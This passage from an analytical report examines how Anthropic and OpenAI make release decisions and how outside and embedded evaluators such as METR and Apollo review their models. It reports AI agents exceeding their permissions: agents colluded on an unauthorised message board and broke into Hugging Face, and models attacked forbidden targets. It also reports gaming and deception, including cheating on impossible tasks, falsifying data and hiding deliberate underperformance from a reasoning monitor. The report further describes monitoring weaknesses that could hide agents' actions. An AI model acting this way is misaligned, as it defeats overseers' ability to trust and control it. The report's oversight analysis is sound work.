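| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redactions and a veto | Minor changes to wording and method |
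| Study of Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Redactions only | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

The last row refers to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

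The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's independence. Anthropic redacted little when it could veto METR's work, partly because METR had seen fewer secrets. Once METR had better access and Anthropic had no veto, the company had much more to redact. Readers got the judgement of a better-informed reviewer but had to take more of it on trust. This required considerable trust, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

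## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group, the board committee and release decisions

At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model, but a committee of OpenAI's directors has explicit power to stop a release. OpenAI publishes a great deal about its tests but very little about the discussions that follow them, so outsiders know little about how the committee uses this power.

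### From test results to a release decision

Under the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of danger. High models need safeguards against severe harm before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

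Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they decide in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence, such as laboratory trials. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision.

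The group is probably competent but not very independent by the bank supervisors' test for effective challenge. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay might not be reappointed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

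The Safety Advisory Group also both assesses risks and recommends what to do about them. OpenAI tells it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction is reasonable for an adviser, but people who know they must recommend something non-disruptive may be slower to conclude that a risk is high.

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had a firmer rule. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI limited development and release according to a model's risk level, and could release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version instead relies on a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI considered it a mistake to measure safeguards by repeating the capability tests with them switched on. The objection was reasonable,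 since a model that refuses a tester's question may answer a cleverer version of it. But the change also left the Safety Advisory Group without a fixed score to cite when executives want to go ahead.

### The committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, oversees these decisions. Under the 2025 framework, it can review a decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse the decision.

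The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change. Under the terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

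The committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but is not a board member. The committee can therefore act much faster than Anthropic's trust, which would have to replace directors first.

OpenAI does not need the committee's approval for each release. The committee steps in only if it notices a problem and chooses to act, and the framework doesn't promise it a copy of every Capabilities Report. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had added safeguards. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, citing confidentiality. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the releases the committee had delayed or changed without revealing anything about the models.

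### What directors were told in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had trouble finding out whether safety reviews had taken place. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey writes that chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

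Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India before the joint board had reviewed it. According to Hagey, directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them after a long board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. In 2024, Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version without prior review.

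The 2023 dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned within days. Toner left the board, and in May 2024 she told the *TED AI Show* podcast that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well the processes worked.

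Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated and found that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, in which the firm blamed the dismissal on a breakdown of trust. This finding does not refute Toner's account, because a director may think a product is safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who misstates who approved it.

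Later testimony weakened other parts of the case against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss him, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said much of the material in his memo to the other directors came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The directors had therefore relied partly on second-hand reports, some from Altman and some about him. Toner's request for the paperwork was a better method because it gave the directors a record to compare with what Altman had told them.

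### Outside criticism of the open-weight tests

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of how it responded to outside reviewers of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Attackers can retrain such a model, so OpenAI's staff first retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether an attacker could bring it up to the High threshold.

Few outsiders had the resources to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results instead, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Over several weeks, the company gave them records of the tests and details of the retraining, and collected their recommendations.

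According to the model card that OpenAI published with gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. These included 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent, so OpenAI adopted only 2 of the other 10. It added training data on fixing faulty laboratory procedures, wrote a new test of that skill and replaced an outdated virology test. It also gave its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations:

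| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing it on the rest. |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, because it covers real problem-solving poorly | The test was a useful extra check, and there were few alternatives. |
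| Judge the added risk only against other open-weight models | Including closed models gave a fuller picture of the risk. |

The third rejection is the hardest to defend. A closed model is less useful to an attacker than an open model with the same skills, because the developer can block a customer who misuses the closed model but can't recall the open one. Including closed models in the comparison makes an open release look less risky.

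OpenAI had a better argument for keeping ProtocolQA, since an imperfect test can still reveal a danger that other tests miss, though it can also give false reassurance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which the model scored below the High threshold. The low score did no harm in that case because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

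The gpt-oss card doesn't explain the eight less urgent rejections, so outsiders can't judge them. It is still the most useful record of feedback that OpenAI has published, because it shows how much influence the reviewers had. Readers can't see this for the Safety Advisory Group.

### Declaring Astra "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that its unreleased Astra model was not involved. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

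On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. One of the two conditions for this designation is that a model can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a well-protected browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

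Two successes are not "many", and an outside firm's results were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the lower designation but took the more cautious view, which is some evidence that its assessors were not looking for the convenient answer. However, the designation did not prevent the release, and it also advertised how capable the model was.

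In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and issued a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law. In September it applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. It is unclear whether OpenAI had updated the framework by then.

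The halt was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company temporarily slowed its work to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. This may have satisfied the framework, because the required halt ends as soon as OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate.

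### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. One of its two main arguments that the safeguards were sufficient was that Astra resists misuse better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the extra filters in OpenAI's products, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get around its training, and Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each of ten prompts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and these prompts were unusually difficult, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs the filters, account bans and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking features.

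The other argument was that Astra is less likely to misbehave on its own. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding computers instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. It writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to do this. That makes low scores less reassuring, including those behind OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but does not specify the limit in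 the card.

OpenAI has said little publicly about who made the decision. Research vice-president Amelia Glaese described Astra's abilities to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In the system card, OpenAI says that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. This account doesn't mention the board's committee or name anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether Altman decided himself or delegated the decision.

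OpenAI has a good reason to keep parts of the Safeguards Report secret, since they could help attackers. That reason doesn't cover the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any disagreement among its members, or whether the board committee reviewed the decision. The timing also gave outsiders little chance to challenge the decision. On September 1, OpenAI announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The system card, which contained most of the evidence, came out two days later, on the day of the release. The National Research Council committee had advised putting the outside review first.

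### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, however, shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a September 28 Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do. Four weeks before, OpenAI had praised the earlier Astra for staying within its authorised scope.

The decision shows that an unwelcome finding by OpenAI's own testers can stop a major product, but it is less clear how this one did. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, the chief executive may have decided alone, or the committee may have used its power for the first time. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. A year earlier, it might have released the same model. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its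 permissions, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, and who objected.

### Who controls outside testers' findings

OpenAI writes its own system cards, so it decides how to summarise outside testers' results and where to put them. Testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish separately. OpenAI says it reviews these reports to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy.

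The contract extracts OpenAI has published give it broader control than that explanation suggests. One requires testers to submit any research publication for written approval and doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Until a model is public, its outputs and the tester's own work based on them count as OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Some testers, including METR and Irregular on GPT-5, have nonetheless published full reports after OpenAI's review.

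These extracts are examples from 2025, and terms vary between testers. SecureBio, for instance, had more freedom to publish its results on Astra. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers still have an interest in being invited back, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this may matter just as much.

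The Astra card does include some unwelcome findings, together with their limits:

| Tester | Finding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tasks. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. | Astra often suspected a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality. |
| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. | Apollo had three days, and Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test. |
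| SecureBio | Astra set new records on two virology tests. With safeguards on, it refused 82.9% of requests that it should have refused. | One answer about evading DNA screening got full marks but might not work in practice. |

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is well aligned. This is an important warning about the prominent claim at the start of the card that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol, but it appears deep in a very long document. The Joint Intelligence Committee's 2002 assessments of Iraq had the same weakness.

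On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of these limits. It acknowledged that not seeing a failure in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. The card's opening summary now directs readers to that discussion, but *Safety overview* (2026), the summary on OpenAI's website, still makes the claim without that discussion. OpenAI could avoid this by letting each outside tester write two or three sentences for the opening summary and agreeing not to edit them except to remove secrets.

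## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside testers work from their own offices on whatever model the developer gives them. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents, and so can check how the company uses and monitors its models as well as what the models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI had tried this only briefly before September 2026, when both chief executives promised outsiders access like that of their own employees.

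### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible. It then asked for an outside assessment of how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, did the work at OpenAI's offices.

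Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also explained in unusual detail what they had been unable to check.

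| Subject | What the investigators could examine | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, and in practice almost only July 7 to 13 | Similar behaviour in training since May, and agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
| Records | 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI's data systems, except through requests to staff |
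| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack | The unreleased model that made up the other 95% |
| Questions | What the agents did in this incident, and why | Whether it was part of a pattern, how training produced it, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were good enough |

OpenAI said it had locked away the unreleased model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The limits on questions, however, were a choice. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be done in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the answer could also shift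 some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

A director deciding whether OpenAI should run such tests again would mainly need to know whether the safeguards would prevent a repeat, but the investigators had agreed not to assess that. OpenAI covered the events before and after the attack in its own 37-page report, published the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators did not see that report in advance and checked none of its claims. The 91 pages of outside analysis covered one week, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of the remaining events.

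More time and data improved the findings. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice because their data had gaps. At first they had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records selected by a simpler criterion, whether the agent had used the main message board during the incident. The investigators then learned that a name they had taken for a project stage belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

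They also tested whether the records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their records covered well over 95% of the relevant activity there. Any evaluator could use this kind of check on files a company hands over. But both the messages and the agent records came from OpenAI, so the check would have missed any agent absent from both.

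The records were often millions of words long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues warned that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might have lied without anyone noticing. One summary described an act of deception without making clear that it was malicious. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". That is true, though the magazine's evidence came largely from the investigators' admissions, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

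METR took no payment for the work, in line with its usual policy. OpenAI did provide free computing, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. During their visits, OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use it by a factor of ten. The investigators could not have analysed so much material without this computing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in public, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

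OpenAI's other comments led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but readers can't see what effect the comments had. These changes may have made the report more accurate, or milder. A short list of them would have helped, just as METR's two versions of its May review let readers see what it had removed from the first.

One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a separate post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The investigator made clear that this was a personal opinion, not the view of their employer or fellow investigators, so readers who find it alarmist can still use the report.

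### First results from a monitoring pilot

METR first tried embedded work in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

METR and Redwood then ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, separate from the Hugging Face investigation. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on an OpenAI computer that never left the building. METR and Redwood released the results on October 22, and The Straits Times reported them in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents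 to get around security limits. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. On this point the terms were worse than those for the Hugging Face report, although both involved the same three organisations in the same summer. Secrecy about a weakness in a monitoring system is reasonable, particularly before the company fixes it, but a sentence on whether the redactions affected the conclusions would not have helped an attacker.

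The exercise got its findings to people who could act on them. Someone would have to repeat the attacks to find out whether the repairs worked. A second visit of a few days might be enough, since the researchers already know which attacks succeeded before.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

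Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty's staff will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the goals Anthropic intended. They are also supposed to watch models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, speak directly to employees, and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who did all this could report whether a risk assessment reached the chief executive in time and what he did with it, which nobody can learn by testing a model.

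Anthropic was still working out many of the details and acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The agreement's value therefore depends heavily on terms that were still undecided when it was announced.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points to the awkwardness of this arrangement. Anthropic defends it by saying the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. It also could not create a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment on its own.

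Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a more serious problem than the fee. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for some common use, it would be criticising a product that other parts of Accenture help customers adopt. Accenture can keep the two teams apart, but its most senior managers are responsible for both.

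More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators on the day of the announcement. They said evaluators should not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. These conditions would allow evaluators to accept a fixed fee from the developer but would exclude Accenture's business group.

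Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would pay for it itself. Those discussions led to the study of Anthropic's AI research that METR published in November. Although METR refuses fees, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Personal ties are harder to remove than fees in such a small field, but using several evaluators with different ties would at least make it less likely that all of them had the same reason to be lenient. The Accenture agreement allows this because it is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic can hire other evaluators, and Accenture can work for other developers. That work could also make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, provided the other developers pay for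 evaluations and not mainly for more consulting.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

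Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

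OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no details of the violations.

Outsiders can't tell from public evidence which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator may share more than the company's rules allow, and the company may enforce those rules more strictly against a persistent critic. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish the information it says the researchers mishandled, but it could show the evidence to someone independent, such as an outside lawyer reporting to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and publish that person's conclusion.

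On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including that committee. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

The warning about fear is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals. OpenAI's staff have seen METR's main contact lose his job, and they have no public explanation of what he did wrong. A cautious employee will tell the next evaluator less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators without asking first.

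### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work with its internal models and systems. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with his own account of Transluce's terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length or extent | Results |
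|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
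| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside models during training | Selected training work | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny. Its findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but a minister judging how well OpenAI manages its risks should not count it as a fourth independent opinion. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

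METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than that proposal. The two have agreed in principle on another, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

The second stage of Transluce's work could reveal the most about how findings reach decision-makers, because OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how test results affect releases. If it goes ahead, an outsider could check whether the people who approved a release had seen a worrying result, which OpenAI's system cards do not show. Transluce may not be able to publish what it learns, since OpenAI usually makes these decisions while a model is still internal.

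### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI's safeguards, that the models do not attempt this in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

The last claim affects how much weight the others deserve. In OpenAI's test, a monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors. If a monitor has an 11% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will miss all of five attempts about 56% of the time. A clean record of internal use would then be weak evidence that nothing had happened. Catching deliberate errors on a test differs from catching sabotage at work, so the detection rate for real sabotage could be higher or lower. Apollo's access to training records and monitoring systems should help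 it find out which.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are much better than a right of approval over the whole text, which OpenAI had under a contract it published an extract from in 2025. They still depend on good faith, because the most damaging evidence about a company's systems will often be confidential.

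The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish information based on them only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could tell readers that it lacked a statement it needed, but not what the engineer said.

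There is a good argument for some rule of this kind, since employees can be mistaken. OpenAI's directors had trouble in 2023 partly because they relied on second-hand claims. But an evaluator could address this by reporting how many people made a claim and whether any document supported it. Interviews are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down, and Apollo's terms give OpenAI a great deal of control over whether the public hears it.

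OpenAI also approves in advance a list of employees who can talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the company would know about the contact before an unlisted employee could discuss a complaint in any depth. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mother Jones, citing Apollo's announcement, reports that OpenAI can also withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Anthropic allowed more access to employees in 2025, when METR could contact its staff privately during the first sabotage review.

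### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Critics say the agreements fall well short of employee-like access, and judging by the published terms, they are right. An ordinary employee can usually ask a colleague a question without permission, but only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also notes that the assessors have narrow scopes and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

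Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised the access, and that nobody had a good answer.

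OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and fears that the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a pilot is sensible. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and an evaluator who works for several developers will learn things that each would like to know about the others. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also mention the staff time an assessment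 takes and the legal risk if evaluators uncover wrongdoing. Legal risk is already a concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

Small projects let both sides test these precautions before anyone sees the most sensitive material. They can also lead to better terms. OpenAI extended the Hugging Face investigation from two days to six once the investigators showed what they lacked, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings after a year of reviews. But terms don't always improve. The monitoring pilot that followed METR's work at Anthropic had restrictive terms on disclosure.

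OpenAI could make its promise of deeper access more credible by setting a date for the next stage and listing the access it will add if the pilots cause no leaks. Otherwise, it could keep running narrow pilots while saying that full access will come later.

### Reporting to executives, boards and governments

The most detailed proposals for a permanent system come from Charnock and colleagues, a group led by GovAI researchers, who published them in September, before OpenAI's agreements. They define employee-like access more precisely than Altman did. They say evaluators should be able to see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and a developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason. By this standard, OpenAI would have to explain why an assessor studying misbehaviour can't read the Slack channels where its own researchers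 discuss it.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. All three can change within weeks, so an evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't tell whether the company later weakened a safeguard or whether a repair worked.

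Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering the scope, the findings and their evidence, the main limits and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would see it before publication and could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether any redactions mattered to the conclusions. Apollo's terms are close to this, except for the rule on employees' statements. The October summary of OpenAI's monitoring pilot is much further from it.

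Three months is too long for an urgent warning, so the proposals also cover whom the evaluator should tell:

- A named senior employee responsible for safety would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response.
- Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
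- As the system matures, particularly serious or unresolved concerns would go to a government body if the company's own procedures had failed to deal with them.

The weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions is one example. A named executive could probably have it fixed within days, and the board would need only a brief report. If the executive decided that the fix would slow research too much, the evaluator could take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. The committee would then hear about the weakness from the person who found it, not only from the executive who had decided not to fix it.

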